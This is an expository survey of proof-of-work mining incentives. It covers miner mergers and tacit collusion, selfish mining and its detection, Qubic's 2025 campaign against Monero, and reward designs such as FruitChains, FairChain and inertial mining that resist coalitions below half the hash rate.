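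The outcome then depends on how quickly the outsiders can add hash rate. They can respond at once if they have idle machines, but the gain could last for months if they need to order hardware and find electricity. Suppose the outsiders all respond together six months after the difficulty falls. The five miners gain 5.84 dollars per block during the delay and lose 2.22 per block afterwards, so they remain ahead overall for nearly 16 months after the outsiders respond. They could then dissolve the merger, but the outsiders would still have their new machines.

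Outsiders may be unable to expand at all. *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* (Kim and Seo, 2024) models miners who each have a fixed number of machines and choose only when to run them. Transaction fees accumulate while miners search for the next block, so miners may wait to switch on their machines until the reward is large enough. The largest miners wait longest, because a large miner that starts early is likely to win the block before more fees arrive. The protocol then lowers the difficulty to keep blocks on schedule.

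According to Kim and Seo, miners all start immediately only if the initial reward exceeds the cost of mining by a large enough margin. The required margin grows with the ratio of the largest miner's capacity to everyone else's combined. If five of ten equal miners merged, this ratio would rise from 1/9 to 1. In an example with one large and one small miner, concentrating the capacity leads to more waiting and makes both better off. Kim and Seo conclude that miners have an economic incentive to join together. In their model, unlike in the mining contest, outsiders cannot offset a cutback by buying machines.

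Miners who compete block after block may be able to raise their profits without a merger or even an explicit agreement. Suppose each of the ten runs one unit instead of nine, with the understanding that all will return to nine if anyone cheats. Each then nets 9 dollars per block instead of 1. A miner who cheated would run 21 units and net 49 dollars per block until the others noticed. Sticking to one unit is worthwhile if miners value a dollar earned after that delay at no less than five sixths of a dollar earned today.

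Economists call this tacit collusion. Boudreau and Shunda (2015) find in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* that it is easier to sustain when luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner, and harder when the prize is larger. In the mining example, all ten miners take part and nobody new can enter. If entry were open, profits of 9 dollars per block would attract newcomers, who would have the same effect as outsiders expanding.

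### Why HaPPY-Mine does not inherit the axioms

Kiffer and Rajaraman also claim that HaPPY-Mine inherits Sybil-proofness and collusion-proofness from the generalized proportional rules of Chen and colleagues. But the factor in those rules must never fall as total hash rate rises, and Kiffer and Rajaraman omit this condition when they restate the rules. HaPPY-Mine violates the condition when $\delta$ is positive, because its factor then falls once total hash rate passes $Q$.

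For example, let $Q$ and $\delta$ both be 1, and suppose one miner runs 3 units while another runs 1. The total is 4, so the protocol pays out 1/4 and the larger miner gets three quarters of that, or 0.1875. If the larger miner ran only 1 unit, the protocol would pay out 1/2 and the miner would get half of that, or 0.25. Since the axioms also cover attackers who switch machines off, this rule is not Sybil-proof.

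With the same numbers, the rule also violates collusion-proofness. If three miners run 1 unit each against a fourth miner's 1 unit, each of the three gets 0.0625. If the three replace their keys with a single key that runs 1 unit, they collect 0.25 in total, or 0.083 each. Every member gains, so the rule fails even the weak version of collusion-proofness.

When the total hash rate is above $Q$, a miner or coalition with more than $1/(\delta+1)$ of it can increase its reward by switching machines off, as long as outsiders don't change their hash rate. This threshold is half the total when $\delta = 1$ and a quarter when $\delta = 3$. A steeper reward, which Kiffer and Rajaraman recommend for decentralization, therefore lets smaller coalitions gain in this way.

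In HaPPY-Mine's equilibrium, electricity costs keep any single miner's share from exceeding $1/(\delta+1)$, but a coalition's share can exceed it. Part of the claim still holds, since splitting or merging keys does not raise the reward if every machine keeps running.

### Unequal costs and mining pools

The lemma assumes that all miners have identical costs, and its result can fail when costs differ. Suppose four miners each pay one dollar per unit of hash rate, while a fifth pays 1.25 dollars. With a fixed reward of 100 dollars per block, the fifth runs about 5 per cent of the total hash rate and earns 23 cents per block. Each of the others runs about 24 per cent and earns 5.67 dollars.

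If one of the lower-cost miners buys the fifth and shuts it down, four equal miners remain and each earns 6.25. The two owners earned a combined 5.90 before the merger, so it is profitable even after the outsiders respond. It involves two of the five miners, with under 30 per cent of the hash rate. The buyer loses very little profit by closing the expensive machines and gains more from the reduced competition. Kiffer and Rajaraman leave mergers between miners with different costs for future work.

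Equal sharing matters in this example because half of 6.25 is less than the lower-cost miner earned alone. That miner would refuse to share equally but would buy the other out for 30 cents per block. When identical miners merge and their joint profit falls, the sharing rule makes no difference, because no division of a smaller total can leave every member better off.

In most mining pools, members share rewards, but each still decides how many machines to run and pays for its own electricity, so these pools are not mergers in this sense. A pool that does not coordinate those decisions gives outsiders no reason to expand, so its members avoid the losses in the table of mergers. The lemma applies to miners who come under one owner or agree on how many machines to run, and it assumes that they publish every block as soon as they find it.

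## Withholding blocks: how a minority can gain

Bitcoin's proportional rule resists splitting and merging only if each miner's share of the blocks matches its share of the hash rate. A miner can make the two differ by selfish mining, which means keeping found blocks secret for a while. Miners are supposed to publish every block immediately, but outsiders cannot tell when a miner found it. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a group with well under half the hash rate can use selfish mining to collect a larger share of the blocks than its share of the hash rate.

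### A private chain, a race and a release

Two miners sometimes publish blocks that follow the same earlier block, which splits the chain into two branches. The protocol tells miners to work on the longest branch they know of, or on the one they heard of first if there is a tie. When one branch pulls ahead, everyone moves to it. The blocks on the other branch become orphans, which drop out of the chain and earn nothing. In 2013 the chain split by accident about once every 60 blocks. A selfish miner splits it on purpose:

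1. When it finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts work on the next one. The other miners keep working from the end of the public chain.
2. If the others find the next block, the selfish miner immediately publishes its own. The network now has two branches of equal length, and whoever finds the next block settles the race.
3. If the selfish miner finds a second block before the others find one, it has a lead of two and keeps extending its private chain in secret.
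4. The others have more hash rate, so they eventually close in. When the lead has shrunk to one block, the selfish miner publishes everything. Its chain is now the longest, so everyone adopts it and the others' recent blocks become orphans.

If the others find a block while the selfish miner has nothing hidden, it accepts their block and starts again.

The selfish miner risks only the first block it hides. Suppose it has 40 per cent of the hash rate and the other miners never build on its block when it ties with one of theirs. It loses that block only if the others find both of the next two blocks, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it keeps all its blocks and orphans at least one of theirs.

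### How large the minority must be

Let $\alpha$ be the selfish miner's share of the hash rate, and let $\gamma$ be the share of the other miners' hash rate that works on the selfish miner's branch during a race. Eyal and Sirer calculate how often each situation arises and find that the selfish miner's share of the blocks on the chain is

$$R = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\bigl(4\alpha + \gamma(1-2\alpha)\bigr) - \alpha^3}{1 - \alpha\bigl(1 + (2-\alpha)\alpha\bigr)}.$$

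For $\alpha$ below one half, this is greater than $\alpha$ when

$$\alpha > \frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}.$$

| Others who follow the selfish miner in a race ($\gamma$) | Hash rate needed to gain | Share of blocks for a 40% miner |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 33.3% | 48.4% |
| Half | More than 25% | 52.6% |
| All | Any amount | 56.7% |

Extra keys don't give a miner more guesses at the puzzle, but extra computers on the network can raise $\gamma$. Blocks spread between computers, many of which do no mining. Eyal and Sirer argue that an attacker could bring $\gamma$ close to 1 with a Sybil attack, adding many computers that pass on its own block and ignore a rival's. If miners instead chose at random between equally long branches, $\gamma$ would be one half however many computers the attacker ran.

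Selfish mining also gives miners a reason to merge. Suppose two miners each have 20 per cent of the hash rate and $\gamma$ is 0. If one withholds blocks alone, its share of the chain falls from 20 per cent to 13. If they withhold blocks together, they get 48.4 per cent, or 24.2 each. The reward rule still pays every block on the chain equally, and the two miners run no more machines than before. But the protocol as a whole fails even the weak version of collusion-proofness, because both members gain.

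The incentive to join grows with the group. While a 40 per cent group withholds blocks, an honest miner with 1 per cent of the hash rate gets 0.86 per cent of the chain. Joining would raise its share to 1.25 per cent and slightly increase the existing members' earnings per machine. Eyal and Sirer conclude that such a group would grow until it had a majority. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, confirm that both sides would want to merge, but doubt that the group would grow unopposed. Miners can join for this reason only if they know about the attack, and then the rest of the network probably knows too and can take countermeasures.

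### From a larger share to more money

A miner that gains a larger share of the blocks does not immediately earn more. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove that no strategy earns more than honest mining until the protocol adjusts the puzzle's difficulty. A miner cannot get more blocks onto the chain than it finds, and withholding blocks does not help it find more. Its costs stay the same because its machines run at full capacity either way, and it loses income whenever one of its blocks loses a race.

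Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks. If they took longer, the protocol makes the puzzle easier. The protocol counts only blocks on the chain, so work spent on orphaned blocks looks like missing hash rate. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) also traces the extra revenue to this adjustment.

The table applies Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formulas to a miner with 40 per cent of the hash power when $\gamma$ is 0. It gives the average number of blocks that reach the chain in 1,000 minutes.

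| | Everyone mines honestly | Selfish mining, before the adjustment | Selfish mining, after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish miner | 40.0 | 34.1 | 48.4 |
| Other miners | 60.0 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| Total | 100.0 | 70.5 | 100.0 |

Before the difficulty adjustment, the selfish miner and the other miners both lose blocks, but the others lose far more. The adjustment restores the total to 100 and leaves the shares unchanged. In this example, the first adjustment comes after about 20 days instead of 14, when the selfish miner is about 169 blocks behind where honest mining would have put it. It then earns about 12 more blocks a day than it would by mining honestly, so it breaks even about 34 days after it started, provided that nobody adds or removes machines.

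Smaller miners need to be better connected and wait longer to profit from withholding blocks. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate that a miner with 10 per cent of the hash rate would need ten weeks to break even if $\gamma$ were 0.9. With 1 per cent, it would need almost two years even if $\gamma$ were 0.99. They attribute the weakness to the difficulty adjustment formula and propose counting orphaned blocks in it, which would remove the gain.

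### The best strategy for withholding

Eyal and Sirer's strategy is one of many. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, compute the best one. In their model, the attacker decides after every new block whether to accept the public chain, publish a longer one, publish an equally long one or wait.

Standard methods for such problems maximise a sum of rewards, but the attacker's share of the chain is a ratio. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore guess a share $\rho$, then add $1-\rho$ to the attacker's score for each block on the chain that it mined and subtract $\rho$ for each one that others mined. If the best strategy's average score is zero, $\rho$ is the largest share the attacker can get. If the average is positive, the guess was too low, so a computer can approximate the largest share by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

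The improvement is modest. When $\gamma$ is 0, a miner with exactly a third of the hash rate gets 33.7 per cent of the blocks, whereas Eyal and Sirer's strategy would only break even. A miner with 47.5 per cent gets 80.2 per cent instead of 78.3. The profitability threshold falls from 33.3 per cent to about 32.9.

The extra gain comes partly from continuing to mine on the attacker's own branch after the public chain has moved ahead. For example, an attacker with 35 per cent of the hash rate who has one block against the others' two should keep working on its own branch and abandon it only when the others have three. This also weakens the proposal to choose at random between equally long branches, because an attacker who catches up from behind can still attract half of the other miners, even if its block arrives late. Under that rule, the threshold is 23.2 per cent instead of 25.

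No strategy can give a miner more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of the blocks, because each of its blocks can displace at most one of the others'. For a 40 per cent miner, the limit is two thirds. A miner that wins every race can reach this limit by hiding each block until the others publish one at the same position in the chain.

Sapirshtein and colleagues also find that if blocks take time to spread, a miner of any size can gain from an occasional deviation. Delays cause accidental splits, and a miner with many blocks on the losing branch would lose so much by conceding that it should try to catch up. But this applies only to long splits. A miner with 10 per cent of the hash rate would need about nine blocks on its branch when the others have ten on theirs. Such a split would almost never arise by accident, so this result hardly changes what a small miner can earn.

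A successful attacker can also profit outside the reward system. It can pay for goods in a public block while hiding a block that sends the same coins elsewhere. If the hidden branch replaces the public one after the seller has delivered, the attacker keeps both the goods and the coins. Sapirshtein and colleagues note that a miner who already profits from withholding can attempt this repeatedly at no extra cost.

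### Several strategic pools

The calculations so far assume that everyone else follows the protocol. *Insightful Mining Equilibria* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a game in which every pool chooses between honest mining and a version of selfish mining that uses spies. A spy joins a rival pool as an ordinary member and receives its mining tasks, which contain the hash of the block the pool is building on. If nobody has published that block, the rival pool is hiding it.

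In this game, honest mining by every pool is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the largest pool has at most a third of the hash rate. The threshold matches Eyal and Sirer's for $\gamma = 0$, because honest pools with spies can recognise a withheld block and always mine on the competing one. If the largest pool has more than a third, it withholds blocks, and so does the second-largest if it is big enough (about 32 per cent when the largest has 40 per cent). For any distribution of hash rate, the game has an equilibrium in which at most two pools withhold blocks.

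The game Zhang and colleagues analyse allows only two strategies, so its limit on the safe size of an honest pool is slightly too high. They count honest mining as an equilibrium for a pool with 33 per cent of the mining power, but that pool could gain by using the optimal strategy of Sapirshtein and colleagues.

Two pools that each have less than a third of the hash rate could still gain by withholding blocks together. With their January 2024 hash rates and $\gamma$ at 0, Foundry USA and AntPool would have earned 65 per cent of Bitcoin's blocks this way. If they had split these blocks in proportion to hash rate, Foundry USA would have received 42 per cent of all blocks instead of the 29 per cent it would have earned by mining honestly, and AntPool 23 per cent instead of 16. Honest mining was therefore not a strong equilibrium, or even a 2-resilient one, if the pools valued their long-run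 share of blocks.

### Looking for selfish miners

Orphans are the most obvious sign of withholding. In a model with realistic delays, *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics* (2015) finds that selfish mining raises their number from 0.5 to about 10.8 a day. But orphans do not stay on the chain, so researchers have to collect them as they appear.

*Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems* (Li, Campajola and Tessone, 2024) looks for withholding in running systems. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) describes a test of this kind that needs only the blocks on the chain. If everyone mines honestly, a miner who finds 20 per cent of the blocks should also find 20 per cent of those that directly follow its own. A selfish miner releases several blocks at once, so its blocks follow each other more often. Li and colleagues applied the test to Bitcoin,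 Litecoin, Ethereum, Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash, and all five departed from the honest pattern to some degree. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, who propose a different rule for choosing between branches in *Inertial Mining*, regard this evidence as especially strong for Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash.

Honest miners can also produce such patterns. When two of them find blocks at almost the same time, each may prefer to build on its own. If one of them finds the next block, it wins the race and has two blocks in a row on the chain. The test also relies on knowing which blocks belong to the same miner, so an attacker can hide its runs by using a new key for every block.

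Even if nobody can identify the attacker, evidence that someone is withholding blocks could lower the coin's price and wipe out the attacker's gain. Bahrani and Weinberg therefore design a strategy that avoids a suspicious pattern of orphans. In their model, honest miners on a slow network produce an orphan at each position in the chain with a fixed probability, independently of earlier positions. Under the attacker's strategy, orphans still occur independently but with a higher fixed probability, so the chain and its orphans look exactly like those of honest miners on a slower network. The strategy is profitable for a miner with 38.2 per cent of the hash rate. An observer who had measured the network's delays separately could still notice the excess orphans.

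### Qubic's campaign against Monero

The best-documented case of withholding is from 2025, when Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' computing power to outside tasks, used that power to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Qubic announced a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, reconstructed events up to mid-October.

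Monero conceals who receives a block's reward, so Lee and Kim combined several sources to identify Qubic's blocks. They collected blocks and orphans from Monero nodes, recorded the tasks Qubic sent to its miners, and obtained records from Monero users who had monitored Qubic's network. Qubic later disclosed keys that reveal which rewards it received. Lee and Kim had attributed 13,000 blocks to Qubic from patterns in the blocks, and 12,989 of them also appeared in the Monero users' records.

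Qubic found 23.4 per cent of all the blocks observed. Its share approached or passed 50 per cent in a few individual hours, but never reached 51 per cent over a day or a week. The block counts also show how many blocks each side lost.

| | Blocks found | On the chain | Orphaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 13,782 | 12,555 | 1,227 (8.9%) |
| Other miners | 45,162 | 43,382 | 1,780 (3.9%) |

Some of these orphans would have occurred anyway. But selfish mining works only if the attacker loses a smaller proportion of its blocks than other miners do, and here Qubic's proportion was more than twice theirs.

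Lee and Kim identified ten periods, totalling 430 hours, in which sustained orphaning suggested withholding. Qubic found 28.3 per cent of the blocks in those periods but only 25.8 per cent of the blocks that ended up on the chain. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so $\gamma$ was close to 0 and Qubic needed more than a third of the hash rate to gain. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts a share of 24.6 per cent, slightly below Qubic's actual share of the chain.

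Qubic had more than a third in five of the ten periods, but its share of the chain clearly exceeded its share of blocks found in only two. In another, it found 38 per cent of the blocks but got only 28 per cent of the chain. Its miners were competing with each other then, repeatedly finding two blocks that followed the same earlier block. Lee and Kim suspect that Qubic had failed to coordinate the miners' tasks.

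Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so a miner can withhold blocks for a few hours and then mine honestly while the puzzle is easier. Lee and Kim estimate that the lower difficulty earned Qubic about 462 extra blocks between periods of withholding. Over the ten periods of withholding and the intervals after them, Qubic still got only 11,045 blocks onto the chain, while honest mining would have earned about 11,505, so the campaign cost it 4 per cent of its mining income.

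Monero users opposed to Qubic reconstructed some of its hidden blocks from its network traffic and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by leaving transactions out of the tasks it distributed, so outsiders could no longer assemble a complete block. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publication reduced Qubic's income.

Qubic may have wanted something other than Monero rewards. It reported selling the coins it mined to buy back its own token, QUBIC, and pay bonuses to its miners. The campaign also brought it publicity. Between 1 August and 17 October, QUBIC's price fell 43 per cent and Monero's fell 1 per cent. Lee and Kim caution that one cannot tell from prices alone whether Qubic benefited in other ways.

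## Protocols that hold against every coalition below half

Selfish mining is profitable because an orphaned block earns nothing and because miners leave their branch as soon as a rival branch is one block longer. FruitChains changes the first rule by rewarding small pieces of work that survive when a block is orphaned. Inertial mining changes the second by having miners stay on their branch until a rival is far ahead. In their designers' models, a coalition with less than half of the hash rate can gain little or nothing, whatever strategy it chooses. A coalition with more than half can still take every reward, and an attacker may be able to assemble one with bribes that total much less than the joining miners would lose from the attack.

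### What the equilibrium requires

Pass and Shi (2017), in *FruitChains*, judge their protocol by a standard they call a $\rho$-coalition-safe $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Honest mining meets it if, with overwhelming probability, no coalition with less than a share $\rho$ of the computing power can multiply its utility by more than $1+\epsilon$ by deviating while everyone else follows the protocol:

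$$U_C(\text{deviate}) \leq (1+\epsilon)\, U_C(\text{follow}) \quad \text{for every coalition } C \text{ with a share below } \rho.$$

Here $U_C$ is the coalition's total utility, so side payments between members do not affect it. The condition covers every deviation and every set of transactions. "Overwhelming probability" means that the chance of an exception becomes negligible as the security parameter $\kappa$ increases. An ordinary Nash equilibrium compares average payoffs, whereas this condition limits what the coalition actually collects in almost every run. It still allows a small gain from cheating, which could be up to 15 per cent when $\epsilon = 0.15$.

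Pass and Shi prove that FruitChains meets this standard for every coalition below half, with $\epsilon = 3\delta$. Here $\delta$ limits how far rewards can deviate from miners' shares of the computing power, and the designer can reduce it by measuring rewards over longer stretches of the chain.

### How fruits protect a miner's reward

In FruitChains, a miner tests every hash it computes against two conditions, a hard one for producing a block and an easier one for producing a fruit. It therefore doesn't have to divide its effort between mining blocks and mining fruits.

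Fruits contain the transactions and earn the rewards. Blocks collect and order the fruits, which is why Deshe's guide to the protocol, *Part 2*, calls the blocks baskets. Each fruit points to an earlier block, and a new block can include the fruit only if that earlier block is recent.

Suppose an honest miner packs a fruit into a block, and a selfish miner then orphans the block. In Bitcoin, the miner who found the block would lose the block reward, but in FruitChains the fruit is still valid, and the next honest miner to find a block can pack it again. To destroy the fruit, the attacker would have to keep every honest block off the chain until the fruit expired, which takes $17\kappa$ blocks. For large $\kappa$, an attacker with less than half the hash rate has a negligible chance of doing that.

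The expiry date also stops a coalition from hoarding fruits for months and releasing them together, which would give it most of the rewards in one stretch of the chain.

FruitChains does not stop anyone from orphaning blocks. Kiayias and Stouka point out that if blocks carried their own reward, the fairness proof would not cover it, because blocks may still be vulnerable to selfish mining.

### From fair shares to a limit on gains

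A protocol is $\delta$-approximately fair if any group of honest miners with a share $\phi$ of the computing power gets at least $(1-\delta)\phi$ of the rewards in every sufficiently long stretch of the chain, with overwhelming probability. Aumayr and colleagues explain how this property limits what a coalition can gain. Suppose the coalition has a share $\rho$ of the computing power and the protocol pays a fixed total of $V$.

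1. If the coalition follows the protocol, it gets at least $(1-\delta)\rho V$.
2. If it deviates, it gets at most $(1+\delta)\rho V$.
3. Deviating therefore multiplies its income by at most

$$\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta} \leq 1+3\delta.$$

The last inequality holds because $(1+3\delta)(1-\delta) = 1+\delta+\delta(1-3\delta)$, and $\delta(1-3\delta)$ is positive for any $\delta$ between 0 and one third. Aumayr and colleagues state the result for $\delta$ below 0.3. With $\delta = 0.05$, a coalition with 40 per cent of the computing power gets at least 38 per cent of the rewards by following the protocol and at most 42 per cent by deviating. Deviating can therefore raise its income by at most about 10.5 per cent, which is below the bound of $3\delta$, or 15 per cent.

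Step 2 needs more than the definition of fairness. If outsiders get at least $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$ of the rewards, the coalition could still get up to

$$1-(1-\delta)(1-\rho) = \rho + \delta(1-\rho),$$

which is more than $(1+\delta)\rho$ whenever $\rho$ is below one half. With $\delta = 0.05$, a coalition with 1 per cent of the power could collect nearly 6 per cent of the rewards without violating the fairness condition. To rule this out, the proof also needs an upper limit on the coalition's own fruits. The coalition cannot find many more than its share of them, and the expiry date keeps it from saving them up.

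Kiayias and Stouka avoid the gap by measuring the gain in percentage points. The coalition gets at most $\rho + \delta(1-\rho)$ if it deviates and at least $\rho - \delta\rho$ if it doesn't, so it gains at most $\delta$ by deviating. They need only a weaker form of fairness, in which a deviating coalition may hurt some outsiders as long as outsiders as a whole receive nearly their full share. However, a limit in percentage points is a weak guarantee for small coalitions. A gain of one point is minor for a coalition with 40 per cent of the power but doubles the income of one with 1 per cent.

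Both arguments require an honest majority. If the coalition could produce blocks faster than everyone else, it could build the whole chain itself and leave out every outsider's fruits until they expired, so outsiders would get nothing however many fruits they found. The exact limit is slightly below half, because honest miners waste some work while messages travel between them. With ten-minute blocks and delays of up to ten seconds, the limit is about 49.5 per cent under the condition used in the proofs.

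### The answer for Bitcoin depends on the utility

Kiayias and Stouka apply a similar definition to Bitcoin and FruitChains with several kinds of utility. Mining rewards are only entries in a ledger, and participants can temporarily hold different versions of it. The definition therefore compares the coalition's best result when it deviates, in any outsider's version, with its worst result when it follows the protocol:

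$$U^{\max}(\text{deviate}) \leq U^{\min}(\text{follow}) + \epsilon\,\lvert U^{\min}(\text{follow})\rvert + \epsilon'.$$

The table shows the largest coalition that cannot gain more than a small amount, for $n$ participants with equal hash rates.

| | Reward, or reward minus cost | Share of all rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, fixed difficulty | $n-1$ | None |
| Bitcoin, adjusting difficulty | None | None |
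| FruitChains, fixed difficulty | $n-1$ | Fewer than $n/2$ |

As Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also found, withholding blocks cannot raise a miner's total reward while the difficulty stays fixed. A coalition that cares only about that total therefore has no reason to deviate, even if it includes all miners but one. Kroll, Davey and Felten had reached a similar conclusion informally in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*.

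Selfish mining can benefit a coalition once the difficulty adjusts, or if the coalition cares about its share of the rewards. Kiayias and Stouka assume that the coalition's messages always arrive first. Under this assumption, the coalition wins every race, so even a small one can gain.

Subtracting costs leaves the thresholds unchanged as long as the expected reward for a hash is comfortably above its cost. This assumes that the coalition decides at the start how many hashes to compute in each round, like a miner who rents machines for a fixed fee. Kiayias and Stouka leave open whether a protocol can withstand a coalition that varies its computing power while the difficulty adjusts.

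Even with a fixed difficulty, Bitcoin's guarantee is slightly less precise than FruitChains', because Bitcoin's $\epsilon$ has to allow for collisions. When two miners find blocks at almost the same moment, only one block can stay on the chain, whereas two fruits found at the same moment can both earn a reward.

Transaction fees can also break Bitcoin's equilibrium. A miner can publish a rival to the latest block that leaves out the transactions with the highest fees. Other miners then have a reason to build on the rival block, because they can collect those fees themselves. FruitChains removes this incentive by dividing fees evenly among the miners of many recent fruits.

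Karakostas and colleagues use a less demanding test called compliance. They start with everyone following the protocol, let participants switch one at a time to whatever pays them best, and check whether anyone ends up committing a specified infraction, such as staying offline or producing conflicting blocks. A protocol can pass without being an equilibrium, because participants may still gain from deviations that don't count as infractions. Proof-of-work systems with per-block rewards pass the test if participants care only about their total reward.

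### Dividing each block's reward by measured work

FruitChains' guarantees require long delays. A fruit can join the chain up to $17\kappa$ blocks late, so miners may wait days before their rewards are final. Fairness takes even longer to establish. Aumayr and colleagues prove it for a similar protocol over stretches of about $160k/\delta$ blocks, where $k$ is the number of recent blocks that miners treat as unsettled. With $k = 6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 19,200 blocks, or more than four months at Bitcoin's pace.

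Their protocol, FairChain, aims to work with much shorter delays. Miners publish workshares, which are near-solutions to the block puzzle, and later blocks record them. At each position in the chain, the protocol divides a fixed reward among the block, any orphans that competed with it and the workshares attached to them, in proportion to the work each represents. FairChain doesn't change the rules for choosing between branches, so any proof-of-work chain could adopt it.

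An older scheme called Reward Splitting also pays orphaned blocks, but it divides the reward equally between competing blocks. Suppose a miner with 30 per cent of the hash rate hides a block and later uses it to compete with an honest one. Publishing immediately would have earned the miner a full reward. The miner instead gets half a reward under Reward Splitting and about 0.3 of a reward under FairChain, so it loses more by creating a fork under FairChain.

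Aumayr and colleagues prove that FairChain matches the guarantee of FruitChains when the windows are long. For short windows, they calculate the attacker's most profitable strategy under each rule. The table gives their results when objects expire after six blocks. They assume that half of the honest miners follow the attacker in a tie between branches, except under FruitChains, where they consider only the cases in which all or none do.

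| Reward rule | Largest share that cannot gain | Rewards of an attacker with 38% |
|---|---|---|
| FruitChains | Below 25% | More than 50% |
| Bitcoin | About 25% | More than 50% |
| Reward Splitting | 35% | 40% |
| FairChain | 38% | 38% |

FruitChains does badly here because six blocks are too few to protect its fruits. It also averages only one fruit per block in this comparison. More fruits would help, but Aumayr and colleagues cite earlier work that found only small improvements. FairChain's threshold falls to 33 per cent if workshares expire after three blocks.

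They also consider attackers with goals other than a larger share. Of the four rules, FairChain best limits double-spending profits for attackers with 30 to 38 per cent of the hash rate. FruitChains is slightly better at protecting honest miners' income from a censor with less than 25 per cent.

The calculations use each side's exact hash rate, but in practice the protocol has to estimate it from workshares. If the attacker has 35 per cent of the hash rate, the protocol needs about 10,200 workshares per block to keep the error below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. These take up 800 kilobytes, although miners can discard them once the rewards are final.

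A blockchain launched in January 2025 uses the scheme, with a target of three workshares per block and a maximum of nine. Even with nine, the same formula does not rule out an error of 100 per cent for a single block. Errors that favour neither side average out over many blocks, but the model behind the table's thresholds assumes no errors. Two of the five authors work for the company that develops this blockchain.

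The 38 per cent threshold is also well below half. FairChain's guarantee covers every coalition below half, but only over long windows and at a fixed difficulty. FruitChains' guarantee has the same limits.

### Inertial mining

Mueller-Frank and colleagues keep Bitcoin's rewards but change how miners respond to forks. Under inertial mining, miners publish their blocks immediately and extend the branch they are already working on. They switch to another public branch only if it is at least $I$ blocks longer. Bitcoin's rule is close to the case $I = 1$.

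If nobody deviates, the chain never forks in the model, and miners behave as they would under Bitcoin's rule. But selfish mining stops working, because it relies on other miners adopting a hidden branch that is published when it is one block longer than the public one. If $I$ is 10, they ignore that branch and the selfish miner has wasted its work. Miners could adopt this rule without changing Bitcoin's blocks or rewards.

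Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that if every miner has less than half of the mining power, inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium for a sufficiently large $I$. A miner's utility is its long-run share of the blocks on the longest chain. The result is exact, so it does not leave room for a small gain as the FruitChains theorem does. The difficulty is that a miner can deviate in countless ways besides selfish mining, and the proof deals with them all by keeping a kind of account:

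1. Suppose that one miner, with a share $\alpha$ of the power, deviates. The others all work on the same block, so the proof treats them as a single miner with a share of $1-\alpha$.
2. Two honestly mined blocks never occupy the same position in the chain. If an honest block loses its place, its replacement must therefore be a block that the deviator hid or built on another branch.
3. The proof charges each lost honest block to one of the deviator's blocks. This is usually the replacement itself. If the replacement comes late in a long private branch, the proof charges the loss to the first block of that branch instead.
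4. Each of the deviator's blocks scores $1-\alpha$ if it ends up on the longest chain, plus $\alpha$ for every honest block charged to it. A little algebra shows that the deviator's long-run share can exceed $\alpha$ only if its average score, over all the blocks anyone mines, exceeds $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.
5. Honest mining scores exactly that, because the miner finds a fraction $\alpha$ of the blocks and each scores $1-\alpha$.

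It remains to show that a hidden block scores no more than $1-\alpha$ on average. With probability $1-\alpha$, the other miners find the next block. The deviator can then publish its own block at the same moment, and a shared random draw decides which one everybody extends. Winning this draw scores 1, because the deviator keeps its block and displaces an honest one, but it wins only half the time. With probability $\alpha$, the deviator finds the next block itself, and the hidden block then scores at most about $1-\alpha$ on average. The expected score is therefore at most

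$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha(1-\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\alpha\right),$$

plus a small amount for the chance that the deviator builds a lead of $I$ blocks. Since $\alpha$ is below one half, this is less than $1-\alpha$ if the small amount is small enough. For a miner with 40 per cent, hiding a block scores about 0.54 and publishing it scores 0.60. The first block of a long private branch may also be charged with later losses, but such branches are so rarely successful that these add very little.

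The chance that a miner who starts level ever gets $I$ blocks ahead of the others is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{I}.$$

A miner with 40 per cent of the total has about a 2 per cent chance of ever leading by 10 blocks. With 45 per cent, it has about the same chance of leading by 20, and with 49 per cent, of leading by 100. $I$ therefore has to grow as a miner approaches half of the total, both because long leads become more likely and because publishing loses its advantage over hiding.

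The theorem concerns individual miners, but the argument extends to coalitions. If everyone else follows the rule, a coordinated coalition is in the same position as one miner with its combined power. Members who work on different branches at the same time do no better than a single miner who chooses between those branches at random. A coalition below half therefore cannot raise its total share if $I$ is large enough for its combined power. A value of $I$ chosen for a largest miner with 30 per cent of the power may be too small if several miners with a combined 45 per cent act together.

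Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not calculate how large $I$ must be. They conjecture that a practical value is enough unless the largest miner is extremely close to half. Their model also leaves out network delays, which could cause long splits when $I$ is large. Suppose a delay leaves two equal groups of honest miners working on different branches. With $I = 10$, neither group would switch until one branch was 10 blocks ahead, which would take an average of about 100 blocks, or 17 hours. Under Bitcoin's rule, such a split usually ends with the next block.

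### Why half is the limit

A majority can defeat any fixed value of $I$. If a coalition with 60 per cent of the hash rate builds a private branch, its lead grows on average by one block for every five that anyone finds. It would lead by 100 blocks after about three and a half days, or about five weeks with 51 per cent. Once the others switch to its branch, they lose everything they mined in the meantime, and the coalition can start again. This limit is unrelated to the threshold of half for mergers under HaPPY-Mine, which depended on outsiders buying more machines.

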